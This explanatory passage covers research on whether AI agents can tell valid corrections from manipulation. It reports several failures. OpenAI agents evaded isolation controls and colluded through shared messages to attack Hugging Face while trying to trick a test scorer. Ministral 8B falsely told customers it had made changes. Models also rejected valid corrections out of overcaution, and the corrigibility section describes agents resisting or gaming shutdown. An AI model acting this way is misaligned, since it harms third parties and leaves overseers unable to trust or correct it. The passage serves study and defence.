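The larger non-reasoning models did well. The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse, especially when helping a user who had received the advice. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when it received the advice itself and −0.14 when it was helping a user. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer reasoning models may not share the weakness.

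The correlation with the rational model measures consistency, so a language model that believed strangers were kinder than close friends could still score highly if it trusted strangers more. The comparison with people partly guards against this. The prompts also made the motives hard to overlook, because they gave the size of each incentive and all 16 combinations appeared in the same conversation.

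### Real advertising

Speakers in advertisements don't usually state how much they are earning. Wu and colleagues' third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the product, the channel's concern for its viewers and the value of the deal to the channel, giving each rating in a separate conversation. Their correlations with the rational model were now between −0.01 and 0.19.

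Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of these increases were statistically significant, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. The models were also more consistent on short advertisements than on long ones. With one of the prompts, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because six of its 24 correlations are zero to at least 14 decimal places, probably because of a problem in fitting the rational model.

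These results don't show that the models believed the advertisements. Every channel had a sponsor, so incentives probably varied much less than in the credit card scenario, where the bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000. An advertisement may also contain real information about the product, which a sensible reader would use but the rational model leaves out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been responding to evidence of the speaker's competence. Nobody gave the same advertisements to people, whose judgments might also have shown low correlations. The effect of the extra sentence is more informative because it suggests the models could take motives into account but often didn't unprompted.

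### Agents with an adviser

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether advice changes what newer models do. They used three environments:

- In web navigation (4 tasks), the agent follows links between real websites to find a safe download of a video game, and fails if it reaches a virus.
- In online commerce (10 tasks), it chooses the best of four second-hand listings, which include a real scam.
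- In code merging (10 tasks), it chooses between four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely repairs a security flaw.

Before each decision, the agent reads one or two sentences from an adviser, played by GPT-5, which already has the right answer. The helpful adviser argues for that answer. The malicious adviser argues against it or for a bad alternative, such as by presenting a suspiciously cheap classic car as a bargain. The agent's prompt doesn't identify the adviser as helpful or malicious. Six models played the agent: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

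| Average success | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online commerce | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| All three | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice cut success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In online commerce, these models succeeded slightly less often with a malicious adviser than the 25% expected from picking a listing at random.

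Being good at a task gave little protection against malicious advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and environment, success without an adviser correlated only weakly with success under a malicious one (0.28, which could easily be chance). Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 10 points in code merging but fell from 75% to zero in web navigation. There were only four web tasks, so each accounts for 25 points and differences between individual models mean little. The evidence that malicious advice lowers success overall is much stronger, because success fell in all 18 combinations.

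The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (entirely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, and every model rated helpful advice higher. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise bad advice but don't check it because they trust advisers too readily. They suggest that training models to satisfy people's requests may be one cause.

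The ratings fit this explanation but don't prove it. Under the ordinary prompt, the agent had to give only its choice, with no explanation, so the rating question may have prompted an evaluation it would not otherwise have made. Some of the judgements were also weak. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave malicious advice an average rating of only −0.17. And the web prompt described the task as a game, which could have made the models less careful than they would be with a customer's computer. Still, Kariyappa and Suh found a similar pattern in their experiment, where Gemma recognised conflicts between instructions when asked about them but then ignored them in its answers.

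### Choosing without seeing the advice

If models judge an action better than they resist an argument for it, software can separate the two. Robinson and colleagues built what they call a vigilance harness, which sends the model three separate queries:

1. The first contains the advice and asks which action it recommends.
2. The second names that action without the adviser's arguments and asks for its value, v, from −1 to 1.
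3. The third asks what the agent would do without any advice.

The harness then updates its trust in the adviser, λ, which lies between 0 and 1. It first converts the value into the likelihood that a benevolent adviser would recommend such an action:

ℓ = (1 + v) / 2

The likelihood for a malicious adviser is 1 − ℓ. Bayes' rule combines these with the previous trust:

P = ℓλ / (ℓλ + (1 − ℓ)(1 − λ))

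The harness moves only part of the way to this new estimate. The distance depends on a step size, α, and on how strongly positive or negative the value was:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ)

Finally, it compares the new trust, λ, with τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds on its own. If the two recommended actions differ, the agent follows the advice when λ is greater than τ and its own choice when τ is greater.

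Suppose the agent starts with a trust of 0.5 in an adviser, the step size is 0.5 and the agent's own competence is 0.7. The adviser recommends a listing that the model values at −0.6. Then ℓ and P are both 0.2. The new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41, which is less than the agent's competence of 0.7, so the agent buys the listing it would have chosen anyway.

Good advice has a harder time than one might expect:

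| Value of the first piece of advice | Trust afterwards | Which action the agent takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.6 | 0.41 | Its own |
| 0 | 0.50 | Its own |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | Its own |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | Its own |
| 0.9 | 0.70 (just above) | The adviser's |
| 1 | 0.75 | The adviser's |

With these settings, a first piece of positively valued advice raises trust to 0.5 + v²/4, so it prevails only if the model values it above about 0.89. Advice valued at 0.8 would prevail on the second occasion, when trust reaches 0.77. If an agent's own competence is above 0.75, no first piece of advice can prevail.

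### How much good advice the harness loses

This arithmetic explains much of the result. Under malicious advice, the harness raised average success from 30.6% to 66.9%, close to the 71.2% that agents achieved with no adviser. Under helpful advice, it lowered success from 91.1% to 73.9%. Agents therefore kept only 2.7 of the 19.9 points that helpful advice had added over working alone, although the paper describes the benefits of good advice as largely retained.

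Without a harness, an agent that ignored every adviser would have succeeded 71.2% of the time. On these averages, the harness does better than ignoring advice only if more than about 61% of advisers are helpful. Above about 68%, following advice without the harness does better than either. The task sets are far too small for these percentages to be precise, but the results show that the harness, as set up here, often amounts to ignoring advice.

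A different value of τ could have kept more of the benefit. Robinson and colleagues normally set τ to each model's measured success rate, and also tried three fixed values. The effects are easiest to see in online commerce and code merging, where each task is a single decision.

| Setting of τ | Effect on first advice | Success with malicious advice (commerce, code) | Success with helpful advice (commerce, code) |
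| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Always follow it | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.5 | Follow it if its value is positive | 58%, 55% | 93%, 100% |
| Measured competence | Follow it if its value is high | 67%, 63% | 72%, 83% |
| 0.8 | Never follow it | 67%, 67% | 70%, 68% |

If helpful and malicious advisers were equally common, a τ of 0.5 would give the best average in both environments. The measured setting is probably too strict because λ is a cautious estimate of whether the adviser is benevolent, while τ is a success rate. A benevolent adviser who knows the right answer would succeed far more often than λ suggests. In web navigation, however, a τ of 0.5 did badly with both advisers. Models gave even the right next link an average value of only 0.05, perhaps because every page looked dangerous, so a positive value was a poor guide.

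The harness therefore depends on the model's ability to evaluate actions. The researchers also tested it on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, where models were worse at recognising harmful moves. A simple warning worked better there.

That warning, the researchers' other remedy, told the agent that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and to follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. In the three main environments, the warning raised success under malicious advice by 18.1 points, half as much as the harness did, and lowered success under helpful advice by 15.6 points, nearly as much as the harness did. In code merging, it raised success under malicious advice by less than a point. Some of its effect may come from making the agent less willing to follow any advice, which tests can distinguish from an ability to tell good advice from bad. The warning uses less computing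 power than three queries, and a business can add it to any model in a minute.

### Reasons, reputations and the shop

The harness protects the model from persuasive language by leaving the adviser's arguments out of the query that values the action, but this also leaves out any good arguments. For instance, the customer's correction of the delivery date is convincing because of the explanation that comes with it. If the query contained only "treat this refund as in time", the model would have to find the error in the date by itself. The shop could instead extract any checkable facts from the customer's message, compare them with the order record and include the confirmed ones in the query.

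The harness also can't assess the attached policy document. Whether paying 240 pounds immediately is good or bad depends on whether the shop has lifted its limit, so the model can't evaluate that action without first determining whether the document is genuine.

An adviser who behaves well for a while can also gain enough trust that the agent later follows its harmful advice. If the earlier example continues with three pieces of advice, each valued at 0.9, trust rises to about 0.90. A fourth piece valued at −0.6 lowers trust only to 0.84. This is still above 0.7, so the agent takes an action that it has judged harmful. The main experiments didn't test this case because their advisers were either consistently helpful or consistently malicious. A designer could prevent the error by making the agent reject any advice with a negative value, whatever the adviser's reputation.

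A single number for trust also mixes competence with benevolence. A friendly adviser who is often wrong and a skilled one who is hostile may both score 0.4, although the friendly one may be reliable on another subject and the hostile one will probably look for a better opportunity to mislead. Most of a shop's customers also contact it too rarely for the harness to form any estimate of them.

### When the adviser is another agent

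Agents increasingly take advice from each other, and another agent's motives can be harder to interpret. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were taking a cybersecurity test under reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible. They were supposed to work alone but discovered they could leave each other messages in shared software.

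METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

Robinson and colleagues quote the published reasoning of an agent that at first held back because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and because its task concerned the test's target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!" and ran the code. It treated the message as permission, although the sender had no authority over it. The message also contained no evidence against the agent's earlier judgement, which had been correct.

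Robinson and colleagues describe the incident as a few maliciously aligned agents persuading others, but METR's account suggests that malice wasn't necessary. The agents' main goal was to learn how to trick the test's automated scorer. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part.

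A check on incentives would have raised little concern about such a message, because sender and receiver both stood to gain from a successful cheat. Shared gains normally make advice more credible, as they did for the people in Oktar's second experiment. OpenAI and Hugging Face stood to lose, but a calculation about two agents leaves out their interests. The vigilance harness could make the same mistake if it valued actions only by whether they helped the agent complete its task. The agent needs to know which actions its principals permit before it estimates an adviser's motives.

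The number of agents that joined the attack wasn't good evidence either. About 95% of them were instances of the same research model, and they were reading the same board, so their agreement was far from independent.

Some agents did try to verify who was writing to them. After one accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, an agent introduced cryptographic signatures for important messages. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. METR found one agent that apparently trusted a signature without checking it, then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation. Even a valid signature would have made no difference, because no agent had the authority to approve the attack. The agents' veto system had similar weaknesses. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent.

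Training may have made the agents more receptive to their peers. METR notes that they may have taken requests on the board for instructions, and that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings, though the investigators couldn't test this explanation. OpenAI's technical report gives it some support. In earlier training, OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. It believes the habit grew out of practice with an official collaboration tool, where cooperating with other agents is useful. The report lists messages between models among the causes of the incident, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

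OpenAI now plans to train and test agents for robustness against messages from unverified channels. If that training only rewarded agents for ignoring such messages, they could also ignore a peer who may be reporting a real error, which would repeat the harness's problem with good advice. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's production software and system prompt, which tells agents to stay within bounds, reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level.

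## Testing whether a model tells correction from manipulation

A warning or a vigilance harness can make an agent resist more bad advice without making it better at judging advice. To distinguish better judgment from greater resistance, a test needs cases where the person pressing the agent is right as well as cases where that person is wrong.

### Two rates and two measures

Let H be the share of cases in which an agent yields to someone who is right, and F the share in which it yields to someone who is wrong. Suppose a shop tests three agents on customers who dispute a delivery date:

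| Agent | Yields to right customers (H) | Yields to wrong customers (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 | 2.0 |

A shop that measured only F would rate B and C equally good, although C rejects nearly every valid correction. A and B are equally able to tell right customers from wrong ones, and they differ on both rates only because B requires stronger evidence before it accepts a correction.

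The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. The theory assumes that in each case the agent reaches some degree of conviction, x, that the other person is right. Conviction varies from case to case along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is d′/2 when the person is right and −d′/2 when the person is wrong. The agent yields whenever x is above a threshold, c. This gives

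H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The reverse operation, z, turns a share back into a point on the curve, so z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity, and averaging them and changing the sign gives the bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For agent B, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2, so its sensitivity, d′, is about 2 and its bias, c, is about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the agent yields equally often whoever is right. A negative bias means it yields easily, and a positive bias means it is reluctant to yield.

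Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a common solution, which is to add 0.5 to the number of times the agent yielded and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate. The paper also uses hypnosis to show why the two measures should be kept apart. Hypnosis sometimes helps people recall more, but it also produces more false memories, so it may only make people readier to report memories they are unsure of. Similarly, a model that accepts more corrections after an update may have become more compliant without getting better at telling correction from manipulation.

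Accuracy alone can hide the same difference. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call a tool. The models' accuracies were 65% and 64%, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. A developer who saw only the accuracies couldn't know that the first model should call the tool more often and the second less often.

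### Seven models under pressure

Basta and colleagues used these measures to compare seven models. Each model first answered about 1,860 questions, four times each, on subjects such as law, health and mathematics. For each model, the researchers kept up to 150 questions that it got right all four times and up to 150 on which it gave the same wrong answer all four times. A simulated user then pressed for a different answer, which was wrong for the first set and right for the second. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument. This produced about 23,000 conversations.

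| Model | Yielded to wrong users who claimed authority | Yielded to right users who claimed authority | d′ with claimed authority | d′ with a cited textbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5.3% | 55.5% | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Ministral 3B | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Ministral 8B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Ministral 14B | 74.7% | 90.2% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
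| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.0% | 92.0% | 0.48 | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Only the GPT-6 models distinguished correction from manipulation well, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. They still rejected about two in five valid corrections from users who claimed authority. Llama accepted nearly all the valid corrections but also often gave up right answers, so its acceptance rate alone would be misleading.

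The agents couldn't open the textbooks, but a citation made five of the seven models more ready to yield than plain disagreement did. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles had an extra clue. Even so, citations lowered the sensitivity of DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. DeepSeek yielded to 97.3% of the wrong users with invented books and 92.7% of the right users with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

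Stronger wording rarely made models more likely to yield. Four people had rated how much pressure each statement put on the listener, with "I work in this field" near the bottom for claimed authority and "one of the recognised authorities on this subject" at the top. In conversations with a single challenge, only Ministral 14B yielded significantly more often to stronger statements. For the GPT-6 models, each extra point of rated pressure almost halved the odds of yielding, although some of the separate estimates by type of pressure weren't reliable. When the pressure rose over several turns, agents were most likely to yield at the first turn in 55 of 56 combinations of model, pressure and type of question. That result is less informative, because only agents that had already held out twice reached the third turn.

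### Answers and actions

The same researchers also tested the customer support agent mentioned at the start, which may change an account's email address only after the system has verified the customer. They ran 10,080 conversations based on thirty invented accounts. Five models (DeepSeek, Llama, Ministral 14B and both GPT-6 models) never changed an address, or claimed to have changed one, without valid verification in 960 conversations each. They also acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Llama was among these five even though it had given up nearly every right answer in the first experiment.

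Of the other two models, Ministral 3B broke the policy in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of these violations followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B seldom changed an account without verification, but it refused about half of the verified requests. In another 20%, it did not call the tool but told the customer that it had made the change, so a test that checked only its replies would have counted these cases as successes.

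Llama probably behaved well in large part because of how the task was set up. On the exam questions, it could check the user's claim only against its own working. In the account conversations, it had the system's verification message, and its instructions said to trust that message and described what to do in each case. The usual formulas give the five successful models a d′ of at least about 5.3 on this task, far above any result on the exam questions.

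There were no violations in 960 conversations, but even if those conversations were independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 divided by 960). They weren't fully independent, because all thirty accounts came from one template. A different kind of request might also produce different results.

### What else could raise or lower the sensitivity

GPT-6's sensitivity of about 1.6 doesn't prove that it recognises valid corrections. As Basta and colleagues acknowledge, the users who were right and the users who were wrong argued about different questions, which may have differed in difficulty. A model might just give up its wrong answers more easily. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often when their first answer was wrong, and suggests that they were less confident in those answers.

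The control conversations, in which the user only asked the model to double-check its answer, support this explanation. All seven models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. Ministral 8B changed 33% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones. This gives a d′ of 1.29, higher than under any kind of pressure, even though the user hadn't suggested an answer.

Differences in question difficulty can also lower measured sensitivity. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open-weight models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers agreed on a wrong one, but corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six agreed on the right one. Those rates imply a d′ of about −0.3, as if the models were picking out bad advice to follow. They suggest that the questions a model gets wrong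 are likely to be harder, and that an answer without reasons may not be enough to help it.

Basta and colleagues name several further limits. They tested only questions that each model answered consistently, so the results may not apply where a model is unsure. The agents asked a clarifying question in 16.9% of the conversations about exam questions, and the scripted user never answered. Both formulas also assume that conviction varies equally whether the user is right or wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no decisions. But these models mostly reported confidence between 83 and 99, even when they were wrong, so their own ratings would be of little use.

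### The evidence gate

Basta and colleagues then tried to improve sensitivity with an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. The agent should re-check its answer when a user insists or claims expertise, but should change it only for a specific argument or fact that survives checking. If the user gives no reason, the agent should ask for one. The researchers compared this instruction with an ordinary prompt and with a short warning not to simply agree with the user. The table shows the results for users who claimed authority.

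| Model and prompt | Yielded to wrong users | Yielded to right users | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, ordinary prompt | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama, short warning | 78.7% | 96.5% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| Llama, evidence gate | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Luna, ordinary prompt | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, short warning | 4.0% | 48.6% | 1.68 | 0.88 |
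| GPT-6 Luna, evidence gate | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.86 | 1.40 |

The gate cut Llama's rate of yielding to wrong users from 0.97 to 0.11, but it also cut the rate for right users from 0.99 to 0.38. Llama's bias moved by 2.77 and its sensitivity by 0.70, so most of the change was a greater reluctance to yield to anyone. The short warning produced about the same sensitivity as the gate and preserved nearly all the valid corrections, but it stopped far fewer of the invalid ones.

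Even the gain of 0.70 is doubtful. With the ordinary prompt, Llama held out against only about four of 150 wrong users and about two right ones, so the estimate would have changed considerably if a few conversations had gone differently. The 95% interval for its starting sensitivity runs from −0.40 to 0.91, almost up to the value with the gate. The estimate also depends on the assumption of equal variation. If Llama's conviction varied about 1.3 times as much when the user was right as when the user was wrong, a change of threshold alone could produce all four of its rates under the ordinary prompt and the gate.

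Across all kinds of pressure, the gate improved sensitivity only for Llama, and the only gain that remained when the gate was compared with the short warning was for cited textbooks. GPT-6 Luna became less likely to yield under every kind of pressure but did not discriminate better. Ministral 3B discriminated worse when users claimed authority, yielding to 78% of users who were wrong instead of 62%, although that result could be due to chance.

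The experiment wasn't an entirely fair test of the gate. Under the gate, the agent is supposed to accept good arguments and ask for missing ones, but no user in the experiment gave an argument or answered a question. A user who was right but could say only "I'm a licensed professional in this field" was bound to have a harder time persuading the agent. The customer who disputes the delivery date, by contrast, has a reason the agent can check. Nobody has yet tested whether the agent still accepts corrections of that kind under the gate.

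Other attempts to make people or models more critical have had similar results. Qu and colleagues found that asking models to reflect before their final answer made them less willing to change their answers at all. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that players of *Bad News*, a game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation, typically don't get better at telling true headlines from false ones. Earlier studies found that players mainly became more sceptical of both.

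Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that when a model changes its answer under pressure, the change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. A filter that blocks only harmful changes would therefore have to identify which original answers were right. If it relies on the model's own signals, such as its confidence or internal activity, its accuracy is limited by how well those signals separate right answers from wrong ones.

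Hu measured how well such signals separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores for six model families ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5 to 1.7 under the usual assumptions. Neither larger models nor written reasoning removed the limit, but most of the models were small and open-weight, so the signals may be more reliable in newer ones. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a model's initial confidence alone was a weaker signal, predicting harmful changes with a median score of 0.62.

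Hu also changed the models' internal activity directly, along the direction that best distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. This changed how often they revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. Dong and colleagues found something similar for decisions about whether to act. Adding a direction to a model's internal activity moved its threshold, while training on correct answers computed by a fixed rule raised its sensitivity. A developer who wants better discrimination therefore has more reason to use such training, or to provide evidence that the agent can check, than to add another warning.

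### Where to put the threshold

A business still has to decide how easily its agent should yield, and the best choice depends on how common manipulation is and on what each mistake costs. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the rule for any decision of this kind. Suppose the agent has reached conviction x about a proposed correction. Yielding is cheaper on average when

P(manipulation | x) × cost of wrong acceptance < P(valid | x) × cost of wrong rejection

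By Bayes' rule, this is the same as requiring that

p(x | valid) / p(x | manipulation) > β

where

β = (share of manipulation / share of valid corrections) × (cost of wrong acceptance / cost of wrong rejection)

For two bell curves centred on d′/2 and −d′/2, the ratio on the left works out as exp(d′ × x). Taking logarithms gives d′ × x > ln(β), so the best threshold is

c = ln(β) / d′

To illustrate the formula, suppose 5% of the corrections a hypothetical agent receives are manipulation. The odds of manipulation are then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If a wrong acceptance is 10 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, β is 0.53. With a d′ of 1.6, about what the GPT-6 models achieved, the best threshold is −0.40.

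| Cost of a wrong acceptance, relative to a wrong rejection | d′ | Valid corrections accepted | Manipulation accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 88.5% | 34.5% |
| 100 times | 1.6 | 41% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 times | 1.6 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 times | 6 | 99% | 0.01% |

If being fooled is 10 times as harmful as refusing a valid correction, the agent should accept most corrections and tolerate being fooled by about a third of the manipulators. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the agent should accept only about 5% of valid corrections, which lowers its expected losses by just 2% compared with refusing everyone. Over-refusal would then be the sensible policy, and no choice of threshold could make the agent useful. If authentication raised d′ to 6, the agent could accept 99% of valid corrections at the same ratio and be fooled less often.

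On the account changes, the successful models came close to a d′ of 6, much higher than 1.6. That figure measures how well the agents followed the verification report, on the assumption that the report was correct. If a thief has stolen a customer's code, the system will report a valid verification and the agent will make the change.

If an agent yields to a third of manipulators, more of them will come, and the share of manipulation will rise above 5%. If half of all corrections were manipulative, and accepting one were 10 times as bad as rejecting a valid correction, then at a d′ of 1.6 the best threshold would accept only 26% of valid corrections. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Even if each had only a 0.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success.

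Telling a model the odds also doesn't reliably set its threshold correctly. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the researchers changed the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. In 48 of 72 comparisons, this moved the bias towards answering "AI", while sensitivity changed little on average. In the other 24, the models gave nearly the same answer to every text at either share. After the training that turns a model into an assistant, five of six model families gave the stated share too much weight. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, note that people don't easily adapt their thresholds to a task's costs and benefits either.

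A builder should therefore measure H and F again after every change to the prompt, using the agent's own task. Dong and colleagues found that a model's bias on their test didn't consistently predict its bias on other tests.

### A test protocol

Dong and colleagues built their test around pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. For example, a humidifier helps when a room is very dry and does harm when it is dangerously wet. A model that knows what humidifiers do must still read the situation to answer both questions correctly. The same approach would remove much of the difference in difficulty that complicates the results on exam questions. In the shop, the pairs could look like this:

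| What the agent reads in both versions | Version in which it should act on it | Version in which it should not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer says that the machine arrived on 3 April | The order record gives 3 April | The order record gives 19 March |
| A text announces that the shop has lifted the 200-pound limit | The text is in the developer's message | The text is in a customer's attachment |
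| A stored note sends gift-card refunds back to the card | The customer paid with a gift card | The customer paid with a debit card |
| A customer insists on a new email address for the account | Verification succeeded | Verification failed |

An agent that misapplies the gift-card note hasn't fallen for manipulation, so the shop should count such errors separately.

The rest of the test could run as follows:

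1. Run every pair without pressure first. If the agent can't handle the plain versions, as Ministral 8B couldn't with account changes, its results under pressure will be hard to interpret.
2. Apply the same pressure to both versions, and include a control in which the customer only asks the agent to check again. Some customers should give reasons that the agent can verify, and all should answer its questions.
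3. Record the tool calls as well as the replies. Count refusals of valid requests, and count separately any claim to have done something that the agent didn't do.
4. Count questions and referrals to a colleague as outcomes of their own, with their own cost. Otherwise an agent that refers everything will look either perfect or useless, depending on how the shop scores it.
5. Report H and F with the number of cases behind them, then d′ and c with their intervals.
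6. Let attackers revise their messages in the invalid versions, and report their success by number of attempts. Then use the wording that worked best in the matching valid versions.

If part of the test uses yes-or-no questions, some should be reversed so that "no" means acting. Dong and colleagues found that four of the 16 models they checked this way had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased toward the word "no".

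A model's explanation of why it yielded is poor evidence. In 30.5% of the cases where Ministral 8B gave up a right answer in response to an unsupported claim, it denied that the user's message had influenced it, although human coders often disagreed about how to classify such explanations. Hu trained a classifier on the reasons models gave for changing their answers, and it separated harmful changes from beneficial ones no better than chance.

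The number of cases the shop needs depends on what it wants to learn. With about 150 questions of each kind, the interval for GPT-6 Luna's sensitivity under claimed authority ran from 1.43 to 2.16, so a test of that size can distinguish Luna from Llama but not from Luna Pro. Testing for rare and expensive failures takes far more cases. To show with reasonable confidence that an agent accepts fewer than 0.05% of forged policy updates, the shop would need about 6,000 independent attempts with none accepted.

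Even 6,000 attempts would mean little if they all came from a fixed list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on previously published attacks. When attackers adapted to each defence, they fully or substantially broke all 12 well-known defences the paper examined. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. The shop should base the number of attempts in its own test on how much an attacker could gain.

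The last step includes valid versions because an agent can resist attacks by rejecting valid corrections too. Suppose the shop strengthens its agent after each round of attacks until the attackers hardly ever succeed. If the agent now also rejects the customer who correctly says that the machine arrived on 3 April, it has become harder to persuade without getting better at telling correction from manipulation.

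## Whether vigilance conflicts with accepting correction

A shop's agent that rejects a customer's valid correction loses the shop some goodwill. If it also rejects the developer's corrections, the shop may be unable to stop it or repair its faults. A builder who makes an agent more vigilant therefore has to check whether it has also become less corrigible.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set at least four conditions:

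1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates other agents.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. This definition concerns only the overseer, so an agent can satisfy it while ignoring every correction from customers and web pages.

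The conditions are hard to build into an agent that maximises a score, because shutdown normally stops it from scoring. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that gets one reward for its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and another for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, for illustration, that the task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 1 point to either prevent the press or guarantee it.

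| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if the reward for shutting down is between 8 and 12. If the reward is lower, the agent resists shutdown, and if it is higher, the agent might misbehave on purpose to get someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues could balance the two rewards in simple cases, but found no design that met all their requirements.

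They also rejected two obvious remedies. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. But an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and unsure how that satisfaction works, might investigate which drugs satisfy people most and still resist anyone who tried to turn it off. The second is to penalise deception, but this gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

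These results explain why builders can't assume that a capable agent will accept correction, but they don't show that a language model will resist it, because a language model doesn't calculate an explicit score like this as it works.

### The argument for a conflict, and its opposite

The argument that vigilance conflicts with corrigibility has three steps:

1. A vigilant model can reject an instruction that it judges unsound.
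2. A model with wrong values judges by those values, so some sound corrections will look unsound to it.
3. It will reject those corrections, so its vigilance protects its errors.

Suppose training has left the shop's agent caring too much about fast refunds. The developer notices a rise in fraud and tells the agent to hold every refund for a day. By the agent's standards, the rule hurts honest customers for little benefit, so if the agent judged the rule by its content, it would find a reason to doubt the rule.

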